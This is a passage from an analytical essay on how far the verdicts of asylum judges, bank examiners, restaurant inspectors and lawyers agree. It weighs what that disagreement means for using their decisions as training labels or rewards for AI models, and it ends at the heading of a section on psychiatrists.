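For the two Miami judges at the extremes, p is 0.05 and q is 0.88. If the Colombian claims they received were equivalent, they would disagree on between 83% and 93% of them. Auerbach and Sobel's objection has little force here, because the judges would disagree in about five cases out of six even with the most favorable overlap. A model tested against whichever of the two heard the case could match at most 58.5% of the verdicts, by matching all of those on which the judges would agree and half of the rest.

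Two judges with grant rates of 0.40 and 0.60 might disagree on as few as 20% of claims or as many as 100%. Disagreement on every claim is far-fetched, since whatever persuaded one judge would have to put off the other. If their decisions are not negatively related, meaning that a claim one judge would grant is at least as likely as any other to succeed with the second judge, the share of claims both would grant is at least 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. They then disagree on at most 1 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.52, or 52%, of claims. A range of 20% to 52% is still too wide to tell whether such a court is reasonably consistent.

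Comparing the two most extreme judges in a court shows a good deal about those two judges, but much less about two typical colleagues. The strongest evidence in *Refugee Roulette* is about the extremes, as it is in most press coverage of asylum courts.

Fischman also argues that if every claim has one right answer, two judges' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. For the Miami pair, that minimum is 41.5%. If the law leaves some claims open, as Hart's account of discretion suggests, both judges may be right in those cases and the minimum falls. But for neither Miami judge to make errors, the law would have to leave at least 83% of Colombian claims open, which few lawyers of any school would accept.

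Judges can agree and still be wrong, though. In one of Fischman's examples, two judges decide every case wrongly and identically, then a third judge joins who decides every case correctly. Adding the third judge reduces the error rate but increases disagreement. Labels from the first two judges would look cleaner to a developer than labels from all three.

Evidence from Canada suggests that actual disagreement is higher than the lower limit. Disagreement equals q − p only if the more lenient judge would grant everything the stricter one would, an assumption economists call monotonicity. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, tested this assumption using decisions from successive stages of the same case and rejected it. Judges disagreed on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. Since they approved only 14% of appeals on average, two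 judges could hardly have disagreed on more than about 28%.

### Comparing each judge with an eligible colleague

Auerbach and Sobel tried to estimate agreement between typical colleagues. For each application, they randomly picked an "eligible alternate", another judge who had preliminary hearings in the same court on the same day and so could have received the case. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that each judge would grant the application. The model used recorded facts about the case, such as nationality, language, family members and dates, and about the judge, such as sex, earlier jobs and year of appointment.

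This design avoids unfair comparisons between judges who served in different years and could never have received the same case, and between judges who hear special groups, such as children, and those who do not. Auerbach and Sobel also excluded defensive applications, because those applicants usually know who their judge is before they decide whether to apply. They selected cases by filing date, from May 2007 to September 2014, because selecting by decision date would mix old, difficult cases with new ones that ended quickly. They attributed each outcome to the first judge assigned, because they could not tell why some cases later moved to another judge. The final comparison covers 92,218 applications in 16 courts.

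Auerbach and Sobel's method rests on nine assumptions, most of them fairly mild. The assignment of one case must not affect the outcome of another, and the recorded outcome must be the one that the assigned judge would produce. Every eligible judge must have had some chance of receiving the case, and among cases with the same recorded facts, that chance must be unrelated to the strength of the claim. To predict from a judge's own cases how that judge would have decided a colleague's, they also assume that cases are independent of one another, that a judge would treat both groups of cases alike, and that cases with the same recorded facts have the same mixture of unrecorded evidence.

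The last two assumptions are about agreement between judges. One is that two judges who saw all the same evidence would decide independently. The other is that unrecorded evidence would move them in the same direction, so that testimony which makes one judge more willing to grant asylum doesn't make the other less willing. This is easy to accept for a medical report that confirms torture, but harder for an applicant's manner while testifying, because one judge might take a flat, unemotional account as a sign of trauma and another might take it as a sign of lying.

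The gaps between judges were large in New York and small in most other places. New York judges granted 55.8% of applications. Of the court's 20 busiest judges, three were at least 22 percentage points below that average and four were at least 22 points above it. Adjusting for the mix of cases made only one of these seven look less unusual. Los Angeles judges granted only 8.8% of applications, and the 20 busiest were all less than 10 points from that average.

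To turn these estimates into agreement rates, Auerbach and Sobel needed to know how closely two judges' decisions are correlated. If the judges have chances p and q of granting a particular case and decide it independently, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Evidence that both judges would see but the database doesn't record should make them agree more often. Nobody can measure this effect, so Auerbach and Sobel express it as a multiple of a measurable one, the extent to which the recorded facts move both judges in the same direction. The table gives average agreement over the 16 courts under different assumptions.

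| How the two judges' decisions are related | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| As opposed as their estimated grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| Independent, given the recorded facts | 73% |
| Unrecorded evidence aligns them as much as recorded facts do | 78.2% |
| Unrecorded evidence aligns them twice as much | 82.7% |
| Unrecorded evidence aligns them three times as much | 85.9% |
| As closely aligned as their estimated grant rates allow | 88.4% |

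Auerbach and Sobel prefer 78.2%. They consider it more than reasonable to give unrecorded evidence as much weight as recorded facts, because the recorded facts include nothing about the merits of the individual claim. They conclude that disparity between judges is limited, potential agreement is substantial, and earlier writers' blanket condemnation of the immigration courts is largely unsubstantiated.

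Whether 78.2% agreement is high depends on the comparison. It is barely above the highest estimate for the Second Circuit judges who used identical files to decide whether to impose prison, and their disagreement was used as an argument for reforming federal sentencing. Auerbach and Sobel illustrate their figure with a panel of eight judges, seven of whom would decide a case the same way, so two judges drawn at random would agree 75% of the time. A model that always gave the majority's answer would miss one of the panel's verdicts in eight. If the disagreement is instead concentrated in cases that split the judges evenly, a model could match at most about 78% of verdicts.

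The average also hides large differences between courts. Judges who grant almost no applications will nearly always agree. In Atlanta, where 1.7% of applications were granted, two judges granting that share at random would agree 96.6% of the time. In New York, which supplied about two-fifths of the cases in the comparison, agreement under independence was only about 60%. Chicago and Washington had similar grant rates, 29.9% and 33.7%, but agreement under independence was 63% in Chicago and 78% in Washington, where the recorded facts accounted for much more of the variation in outcomes. A single estimate of label quality for "US asylum decisions" would be wrong for most of the courts that produced the labels.

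### Cases that ended without a decision on the claim

Of the applications that Auerbach and Sobel studied, judges granted 29.6% and denied 10.3%. Applicants withdrew 17.5% and abandoned 6.4%, and the remaining 36.2% ended in some "other" way. Auerbach and Sobel count these last three groups, 60.1% of the cases, as "not granted".

According to GAO, a withdrawal is always the applicant's choice, and abandonment can mean that the applicant failed to appear. Court staff record "other" when the judge reached no decision on the asylum claim. This can happen when the government's lawyers choose not to pursue a low-priority deportation and the judge closes the case. Some of these applicants obtained another form of permission to stay. The "not granted" category therefore includes applicants who lost, gave up or no longer needed asylum.

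Auerbach and Sobel had good reason to include withdrawn cases. An applicant who draws a strict judge may withdraw for that reason, and a study that drops withdrawals would then compare a strict judge's most determined applicants with a lenient judge's ordinary ones. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues dropped these cases, which weakens their comparison.

Including cases that close without a decision can make judges look much more alike than they are. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases would close without a decision whoever the judge was. One judge grants 20% of the other 40 cases and a colleague grants 80%. Over all 100 cases, their grant rates are 8% and 32%, a gap of 24 points, compared with 60 points on decided claims. The overall rates alone would allow the two judges to agree on up to 76% of cases, although they can agree on at most 40% of the claims they decide.

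Applying the same adjustment to the published estimates gives a rough upper limit of 71% for agreement on decided claims. The upper limit of 88.4% for all cases means that the estimated chances of a grant under the assigned judge and the alternate differ by an average of 11.6 points. If the 60.1% of cases without a decision would have ended the same way before any judge, the whole difference falls on the other 39.9%, where it averages 29 points. Judges granted 74% of the claims they decided, and two judges who each granted that share at random would agree 62% of the time.

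With Auerbach and Sobel's preferred estimate of 78.2%, the same calculation puts agreement on decided claims at 45%, which is lower than random granting would produce and hard to believe. Either some closures depended on the judge, or the judges agreed more often overall than that estimate implies. If closures depended on the judge, part of the disagreement was about which cases to close, and agreement on decided claims could be higher than 71%. The data are compatible both with judges who mostly agree about the merits and with judges who agree only slightly more often than chance.

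Crediting each outcome to the first judge probably also narrows the measured gaps between judges, because a different judge presided over the last hearing in 28.7% of cases. If strict judges' cases often pass to lenient colleagues, and lenient judges' cases to strict ones, the outcomes recorded for the two groups will differ less than the judges themselves do.

Auerbach and Sobel are right that a difference in grant rates is not a rate of disagreement, and that the widest gap between judges in a courthouse is a poor guide to how the court usually decides cases. But their figures do not establish that judges usually agree on whether an applicant deserves asylum. Testing that would require giving two judges the same file, as the sentencing experiments did.

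The closed cases are a more immediate problem for a developer who wants training labels. About 85% of the outcomes coded "not granted" in this data set contain no judge's verdict on the claim, so they are not normative labels. A model rewarded for predicting them would learn something about when applicants give up and when government lawyers stop pursuing cases. Excluding these outcomes leaves verdicts, but only on claims that the parties and the judges have already filtered.

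Asylum records also can't separate a judge's settled outlook from inconsistency over time. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much each contributes in bail decisions. The study matched similar cases among more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases had the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Simple rules with a few factors, such as age and earlier warrants, reproduced most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates.

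Cases are "similar" here if their database entries are similar. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of decisions that none of their models could explain, and every one involved a recording error, charges outside the county or a detail missing from the data. Some apparent inconsistency in court records therefore comes from errors or gaps in them. The problem must be worse in asylum records, which omit the persecution itself.

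### The bench after 2024

Auerbach and Sobel's cases date from 2007 to 2014, and the immigration courts have since changed a great deal. Judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonpartisan research organization that tracks the courts' decisions. In June 2026 they granted 5.5% and denied 94.1% (TRAC, *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court*, 2026). The decline began under President Biden, during whose term the grant rate rose above 50% and then fell to 32% by the end, and it generally accelerated under President Trump.

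Part of the change is in who the judges are. The United States had 735 immigration judges at the end of September 2024. Over the next two fiscal years, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to 38% of that total. Under Biden, about 5% left each year. The Trump administration hired 192 new judges in 2026 and brought in 53 temporary ones. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026, only 43% had been serving before Trump took office.

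Denial rates also rose among judges who stayed. TRAC identified 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. They may have followed new policies, received weaker claims or feared for their jobs, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations. The group also excludes judges who left or lost their posts, so it may not represent the earlier bench. TRAC warns that nationality, detention and other features of the caseload affect a judge's denial rate.

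Political influence on asylum decisions is not new. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) analyzed nearly six million immigration proceedings and compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality, in the same court and the same five-year period. They attribute 58.5% of the variation in decisions to the political climate and differences between judges combined. They conclude that the merits of the claims matter less, but their support for this is weak because they had no information on the merits. Like anyone who builds a reward from asylum verdicts, they had no objectively correct decision to check against, so they could only compare each decision with other decisions.

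### Labels whose source one party chooses

The federal government is a party to every case in immigration court, and it also appoints and can dismiss the judges whose decisions serve as the model's answer key. In a mathematics data set, neither side of a dispute can change the answers. The Attorney General can also review the Board's decisions, and so influences the precedents that judges must follow. A government that wants more or fewer grants can therefore change what a model learns without changing the model or its training program. Ordinary hiring and dismissal are enough to have this effect, even if the government doesn't intend it.

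If a developer trains a model on verdicts from August 2024 and then retrains it on verdicts from June 2026, many recommendations to grant asylum that once earned a reward will earn a penalty, even if the applicant's story and the evidence are the same. Some of these reversals may be legitimate, because elected governments can lawfully change immigration policy and a refusal in 2026 may correctly apply a precedent that didn't exist in 2024. In other cases the new judge may be stricter or wrong, but the label is the same whatever the reason for the refusal.

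The newer labels would also look better on the usual tests of agreement between judges. Two judges who each grant 38.2% of the same cases can disagree on up to 76% of them, but if each grants only 5.5%, they can disagree on at most 11%, whatever their reasons. A developer who screens labels for high agreement would therefore prefer the 2026 judges' decisions to those from 2024, though the figures are no evidence that the newer decisions are more accurate.

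A model could match 94% of the June 2026 verdicts by refusing every claim without reading the file. If it always did this, it would also stop learning under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), even from the rare grants, because all its answers to a given file would earn the same reward.

Pooling labels from several years gives more weight to an administration that decides cases faster, even if the developer never chose to favor it. Judges typically completed 6,000 to 7,000 asylum decisions a month under Biden and more than 14,000 in June 2026. A data set with 6,500 decisions at the August 2024 grant rate and 14,000 at the June 2026 rate would have an overall grant rate of about 16%, below the 22% midpoint of the two rates.

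Adjusting for each judge's leniency doesn't solve the problem either. The adjustment works only if the gap between judges is stable, and most of the 130 long-serving judges moved, many by more than 28 points. A correction fitted to a judge's decisions in 2021 would not fit the same judge's decisions in 2026. Including the judge's identity and the date as inputs to the reward prevents the training program from treating two different benches as one. Someone must still decide which bench the finished model should imitate.

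Developers would therefore need to record the date, judge and precedents in force for each asylum verdict, and test a model on verdicts from more than one administration. A sharp drop in accuracy between periods would show that the model had learned the habits of a particular group of judges. Stable accuracy would be less informative, because when judges refuse nearly every claim, a model can score well without having learned much asylum law.

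## Bank examiners and food inspectors

Immigration courts rarely learn what happened to the people they turned away, so nobody can check their refusals against later events. Bank supervisors get more feedback, because the public finds out if a bank they rated sound collapses two years later. Food inspectors get a little feedback, because people fall ill after eating in restaurants but seldom know which meal caused it. In banking and food inspection, researchers have also compared how different officials judge the same firm under the same rules, which they can't do with the asylum records.

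### Examiners who take turns

American banks can get their charter, or license, from the federal government or from a state. Both the state's banking department and a federal agency supervise a state-chartered bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits. Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

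Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating, named for its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and a 4 or 5 puts the bank on the FDIC's list of problem banks. A poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance or stop it from merging with another bank.

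*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation to compare state and federal examiners. Comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because banks can choose their supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, changed its charter in 2007 to escape regulators who had criticized its property appraisals and some of its loans. With the rotation, the same bank faces both examiners on a schedule that doesn't depend on its health. A bank's health may decline between visits, but this is as likely to happen before a state visit as before a federal one. Over thousands of banks these changes should cancel out, and any remaining gap is a difference in how lenient the examiners are.

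The rotation doesn't measure how often the examiners would agree, because they never rate the same bank independently on the same day. As with the grant rates of two asylum judges, the average gap only gives a minimum rate of disagreement. If federal ratings are 0.1 points worse on average, and the two examiners never differ by more than one grade, they must disagree about at least 10% of banks. They could disagree about many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

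### How large the gap was

The first version of the study, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), covers 1,042 banks that alternated between state and Federal Reserve examiners and 5,329 that alternated between state and FDIC examiners, from 1996 to 2010. Ratings were on average 0.096 points worse under the Federal Reserve than under the states, and 0.072 points worse under the FDIC. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but because a bank's rating seldom changes, they equal about a third and a fifth, respectively, of the usual variation in one bank's rating over time. Both federal agencies differed most from the states on management, probably the component that depends most on the examiner's judgment.

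The gap also changed over time, from 0.042 points in 2000–2006 to 0.113 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. As with the long-serving asylum judges, a correction for leniency fitted to the earlier years would not have fitted the later ones, when it would have removed little more than a third of the gap.

In a revised version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) attribute 62% of downgrades to federal examiners and 55% of upgrades to state examiners. They describe federal examiners as downgrading almost twice as often, although 62% against 38% is a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio for the Federal Reserve alone is 2.7. A bank's rating therefore tended to follow a saw-tooth pattern. After a first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and at the next state examination upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 5. A data set that kept only each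 bank's latest rating would partly reflect which regulator had examined the bank last.

Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, and some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal team arrived. If banks prepare for the stricter examiner, the measured gap in ratings understates how differently the two examiners would rate an unprepared bank.

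The reasons for the gap are less certain because they come from comparing states, which differ in many ways. The revised version finds that state examiners were more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was high and when the state spent less on training. Examiners were tougher in states where they more often moved into finance, so the paper finds no support for the suspicion that examiners are lenient with banks in the hope of jobs there. The revision also reverses a result from the first version, linking experienced examiners to less leniency rather than more.

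### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, responded to the first version of the study in a long letter. CSBS (2012) objected to the opening example, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, because no state supervised it. The objection is correct and rules out the study's most vivid example, but it doesn't affect the data.

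A more serious complaint was that state and federal examiners work together. They share findings, attend the same meetings and in joint examinations agree on the rating, so crediting that rating to one agency is wrong. But crediting ratings to the wrong agency at random would make the two agencies look more alike, so it can't explain the gap between them. Such errors could create a gap only if federal agencies tended to take the lead when a bank was already in trouble. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence against this, because their results held when they left out the larger FDIC banks, which have joint examinations, and when they left out visits unusually close together.

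CSBS also pointed out that a bank's condition changes between examinations, so a downgrade doesn't prove the earlier rating wrong. This is true of any one bank, but it doesn't explain why the changes would keep favoring the same examiner. Supervisors also changed many ratings between visits during the crisis, which makes those years harder to interpret, but the gap predates the crisis.

Another objection was that the FDIC might simply have changed ratings more readily. Its examiners both upgraded and downgraded banks more often than state examiners did, and FDIC banks made up 86% of the rating changes. The counts in the first version can be used to check this explanation.

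| Examiner | Upgrades | Downgrades | Downgrades as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 284 | 741 | 72% |
| States, same banks | 379 | 233 | 38% |
| FDIC | 2,737 | 3,393 | 55% |
| States, same banks | 2,012 | 1,823 | 48% |

The FDIC did change ratings more often in both directions, but its changes were also more likely to be downgrades. The objection weakens the claim about the FDIC but doesn't overturn it, and it hardly affects the claim about the Federal Reserve. In the revised version, the FDIC's share of upgrades fell from 58% to 46%, so the finding that states upgrade more depends on the version, while the finding about downgrades appears in both.

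The supervisors' strongest argument was that the harsher rating isn't necessarily the right one. They called bank supervision "as much about art as it is about science" and argued that state examiners know local conditions better. The rotation can't settle which rating is right, because it shows only that one examiner is stricter.

### Two inspectors in one kitchen

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, inspects about 11,000 food businesses. When it began planning to post safety ratings at restaurants, both owners and inspectors said that inspectors varied in strictness. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, tested whether peer review would reduce this variation.

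They randomly assigned half of the inspectors to the trial. Stanford Law School reports that these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting businesses in random pairs. Both inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same time, scored it separately and then discussed their differences. According to Elias's (2017) slides, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, the visits took place outside both inspectors' usual areas and the partners took turns leading, which presumably made it harder for one to defer to the other.

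Ho (2017) reports in *Does Peer Review Work?* that the inspectors disagreed 60% of the time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that paired inspectors cited major health code items differently even when they agreed about the risks to food. For example, two inspectors might both notice a blocked sink, but one would record a violation while the other told the cook to clear it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what deserved a citation, which is the normative part of the job. The test was more realistic than the sentencing experiments because the inspectors were in working kitchens instead of reading descriptions.

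The 60% figure, however, counts two inspectors as disagreeing if their lists differ at all, so they can disagree on most visits while agreeing on most items. If an inspection covered ten items and the inspectors agreed on each one 91% of the time, independently, they would agree on all ten in only 39% of visits. A reward that required a model to reproduce an inspector's whole list would therefore fail many answers that another inspector would have given. Rewarding each item separately would look much more reliable, but mostly because inspectors easily agree on the many items that are in order.

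### What peer review changed

Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations. According to Stanford Lawyer, most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors narrowed. Ho writes more cautiously that variability "appeared to decrease". Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial variability remained, but the county still made peer review a regular practice.

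The comparison measures how many violations inspectors recorded on average, so it is evidence about leniency. It doesn't show whether two inspectors became more likely to agree about the same kitchen, because the control group made no paired visits. The extra citations don't prove greater accuracy either. Lenient inspectors may have learned to notice hazards they used to miss, or they may have started recording hazards they already noticed, as their colleagues did.

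In weekly meetings, staff also discussed the items they had disagreed on during the paired visits, and the department wrote guidance on the most troublesome ones. For instance, the health code requires "adequate spacing" between foods, which leaves much to the inspector's judgment. A health department can resolve such a dispute by choosing one reading, because it has the authority to do so for its own inspectors. An AI developer who holds calibration sessions for expert labelers may get similar gains in consistency, but lacks that authority. The developer should at least keep the verdicts that experts gave before the discussion, because the later ones don't show how much the experts initially disagreed.

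The county also adjusted for strictness by comparing each restaurant's average number of critical violations over four inspections with those of other restaurants in the same ZIP code. Since inspectors mostly work by ZIP code, a strict inspector would lower the scores of a restaurant and its neighbors together. However, a ZIP code where most kitchens are dirty will still have restaurants with good ratings. The method was contentious with elected officials, and Ho and Elias warn that it may be difficult to explain to the public.

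Once the ratings were public, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. To find out whether kitchens had become safer, the county had hired independent inspectors who observed food handling without reporting to the owners. They found no appreciable change in risk after eighteen months. The regular inspectors seem to have become more lenient because more now depended on their ratings. Experts whose verdicts train a widely used model could become more lenient for the same reason.

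### Bank failures as a check

Examiners who disagree about whether a bank is safe are partly disagreeing about what will happen to it, so a later failure is evidence of who was right. When two judges disagree about a criminal sentence, no later event would count as proof for both of them.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks fail more often in states where the gap between federal and state ratings is wide. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to become a problem bank later, even after controlling for its earlier ratings. This suggests that federal examiners often saw real trouble earlier than state examiners did. But a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the second finding rests on comparing examiners' ratings with later ratings by the same agencies. Agarwal and colleagues used this measure because so few banks failed.

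Evidence on actual failures is weaker. In the 2012 version, the rating gap accounted for only about 5% of the variation in failure rates across 45 states. The local economy may also explain part of the link, since recessions make banks fail and, the study found, make state examiners more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the rotation doesn't show that leniency caused the failures. Each bank had both kinds of examiner, so there is no comparison group of banks with only one.

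Disputes about rare events take a long time to settle. Suppose two examiners disagree about 100 banks. The lenient one thinks that 2% will fail and the strict one 6%. If we side with the strict examiner whenever four or more fail, we will pick the wrong examiner about one time in seven, whichever of them is right. The outcome for any one bank would be very weak evidence, because both examiners think it will probably survive.

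Supervisors also act on their ratings, which changes the outcome. Imagine ten banks, four of which will fail if nobody intervenes. A strict examiner downgrades all ten, forces them to raise capital and saves three of the four. Only one bank fails, so a reward that compared ratings with failures would count nine of the downgrades as mistakes, including the three that prevented a failure. A model trained on that reward would learn to downgrade fewer banks.

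A government rescue can also make an inaccurate rating look correct. CSBS cites minutes of a November 2008 FDIC board meeting at which officials discussed aid for Citigroup. The bank's liquidity rating was 3, although its regulator was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of cash. The regulator's head explained that the rating was based on the bank's expected position after the rescue. Citigroup survived, so a simple check of ratings against bank failures would count the 3 as accurate. The episode also shows that federal examiners were not strict with every bank.

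Outbreaks are an even weaker check on restaurant inspections. Irwin and colleagues concluded from a 1989 study of King County that routine inspections can predict outbreaks, but Ho and Elias describe the overall evidence as mixed. Ho also cites a study of more than 120,000 inspections in New York in which one routine score had virtually no power to predict the next. A score that can't predict the same restaurant's next score is unlikely to predict an outbreak.

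### How much risk to accept

Two examiners can agree exactly on a bank's chance of failure and still give it different ratings. Suppose a downgrade always prevents failure but is a waste if the bank would have survived anyway. An examiner who wants to keep expected costs down should downgrade when:

chance of failure > cost of a needless downgrade / (cost of a needless downgrade + cost of a failure)

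An examiner who considers a failure nine times as bad as a needless downgrade should downgrade a bank when its chance of failure exceeds 10%. For an examiner who considers a failure four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The first would downgrade a bank with a 15% chance of failure and the second would not, though neither has made a forecasting error. Researchers could check the 15% estimate against the failure rate of enough similar banks, but they couldn't use that rate to determine which threshold was right. Agarwal and colleagues note that the best rate of problem banks is probably above zero, since a banking system that never took risks would lend too little.

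State examiners may have been applying a higher threshold when unemployment was high, out of concern for local jobs and credit. Loan growth was no lower under federal examiners, at least in the short run, so strictness may do less harm than state officials think. This evidence can narrow the disagreement a little, but legislators still have to decide how much risk to depositors and the insurance fund is worth accepting to protect local lending.

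A rating of 2 or 3 combines the forecast with the threshold. A developer who wants to use bank examinations as training data would do better to ask examiners for the two separately. The developer could then reward forecasts based on later bank failures, adjusting for any action the supervisor took. The threshold would have to come from someone with the authority to set it.

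## Lawyers and psychiatrists grading AI answers

A developer who hires experts to grade a model's answers can choose the question, train the experts and have several of them grade the same answer. None of this is possible when the developer instead uses existing decisions by judges or bank examiners as labels, since those decisions were made for other purposes. Hired experts still disagree a great deal, though how much depends on what they are asked and how.

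### Comparing answers and scoring them

An expert can grade a piece of writing by scoring it against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points, or by reading two pieces and picking the better one. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with 51 practicing US lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers graded AI answers to 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to summarize a credit agreement for a regulatory filing, and another was to draft questions for a first client interview.

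Work like this has no answer key, so the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the answers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and the handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with Harvey's rubric or compared the three answers in pairs.

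| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual verdicts that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the pooled verdicts put the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives averages over the 30 tasks. Comparison recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while the rubrics hardly recovered it at all.

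The rubrics did badly because most of their criteria didn't distinguish between answers from different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared these answers criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level answer scored better only slightly more often than the lower-level one. Some rubrics had just two or three criteria. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria were about completeness.

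The result may therefore apply more to these rubrics than to rubrics in general. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Nagl adds that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics are designed to capture. Comparison also has a weakness, because a lawyer who picks the better of two answers hasn't explained why or said whether either is fit to send to a client.

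The intended order is also an imperfect standard. The researchers told Claude how well to write each answer, but nobody established that each "excellent" answer was better than the corresponding "good" one. When they asked another model, GPT-5.4, to pick the better of two answers from neighboring levels, it chose the higher level in only 69 and 67 of 100 pairs, so a lawyer who preferred the lower level may sometimes have been right.

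### How a clean ranking comes from weak agreement

Two lawyers who compared the same pair of levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A single lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Yet pooling the same verdicts produced the rank correlation of 0.908.

Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If every lawyer independently favored the higher level with probability 66.9%, two lawyers would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), almost exactly the observed rate. But a majority of 17 such lawyers would favor the higher level 93% of the time. In the experiment, the pooled verdicts put two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases.

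Yang and colleagues did the pooling with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking. It gives each level a strength, and the strengths a and b of levels A and B determine how often A wins:

probability that A is preferred to B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If A wins two comparisons out of three, its strength is higher by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. More votes make this estimate more certain but don't widen the gap. A ranking can therefore be near-perfect even if a third of the lawyers dissent on every comparison. The same effect occurs in grading. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

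Pooling experts' scores works only if the experts tend to judge correctly and don't all make the same mistake. When lawyers grade with a rubric, adding more of them brings the average score closer to whatever the rubric measures, which in this experiment was not the intended quality. The lawyers who used the rubrics agreed moderately with one another (reliability was 0.442 on the answers that more than one of them scored).

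Claude had written 50 versions of the answer for each level of each task, so lawyers who compared the same two levels had usually read different texts, which may explain some of their disagreement. The 55.3% agreement rate is still a reason for caution about using one lawyer's preference as a label. A model that always chose the higher level would match a randomly drawn lawyer only about two times in three, and a data set that kept only the majority's choice would make a 67–33 split look unanimous.

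### Longer answers

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was longer. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the lower-level answer in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers were unchanged, but their share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much of the original preference was linked to length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then:

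50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length is associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

The preference for longer answers may be partly justified. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker answers. But the pooled ranking looks less impressive once length is taken into account. If length were balanced, each lawyer would favor the excellent answer about 57% of the time, and a majority vote of 17 lawyers would do so in 72% of cases instead of 93%. With the lengths reversed, the majority would choose the answer from the lower level about 70% of the time. Combining votes amplifies a preference that most experts share, whether or not it reflects quality. A reward model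 trained on such comparisons would probably learn to favor long answers.

The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favored the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with about 74% for lawyers with seven years or less. Senior lawyers may care less about length or have a different idea of good work, but the groups are too small to tell.

Yang and colleagues gave eight AI graders the same tasks. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 59.9%, with the lawyers in between. The 89.0% figure is hard to interpret because a grader that always picked the longer answer would have scored 99.3%.

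With the rubric, GPT-5.4 favored the higher level 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. It gave excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also deducted more for errors and irrelevant material (3.0 against 1.9), presumably because a longer answer contains more to criticize. Without the deductions, its average scores ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

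### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

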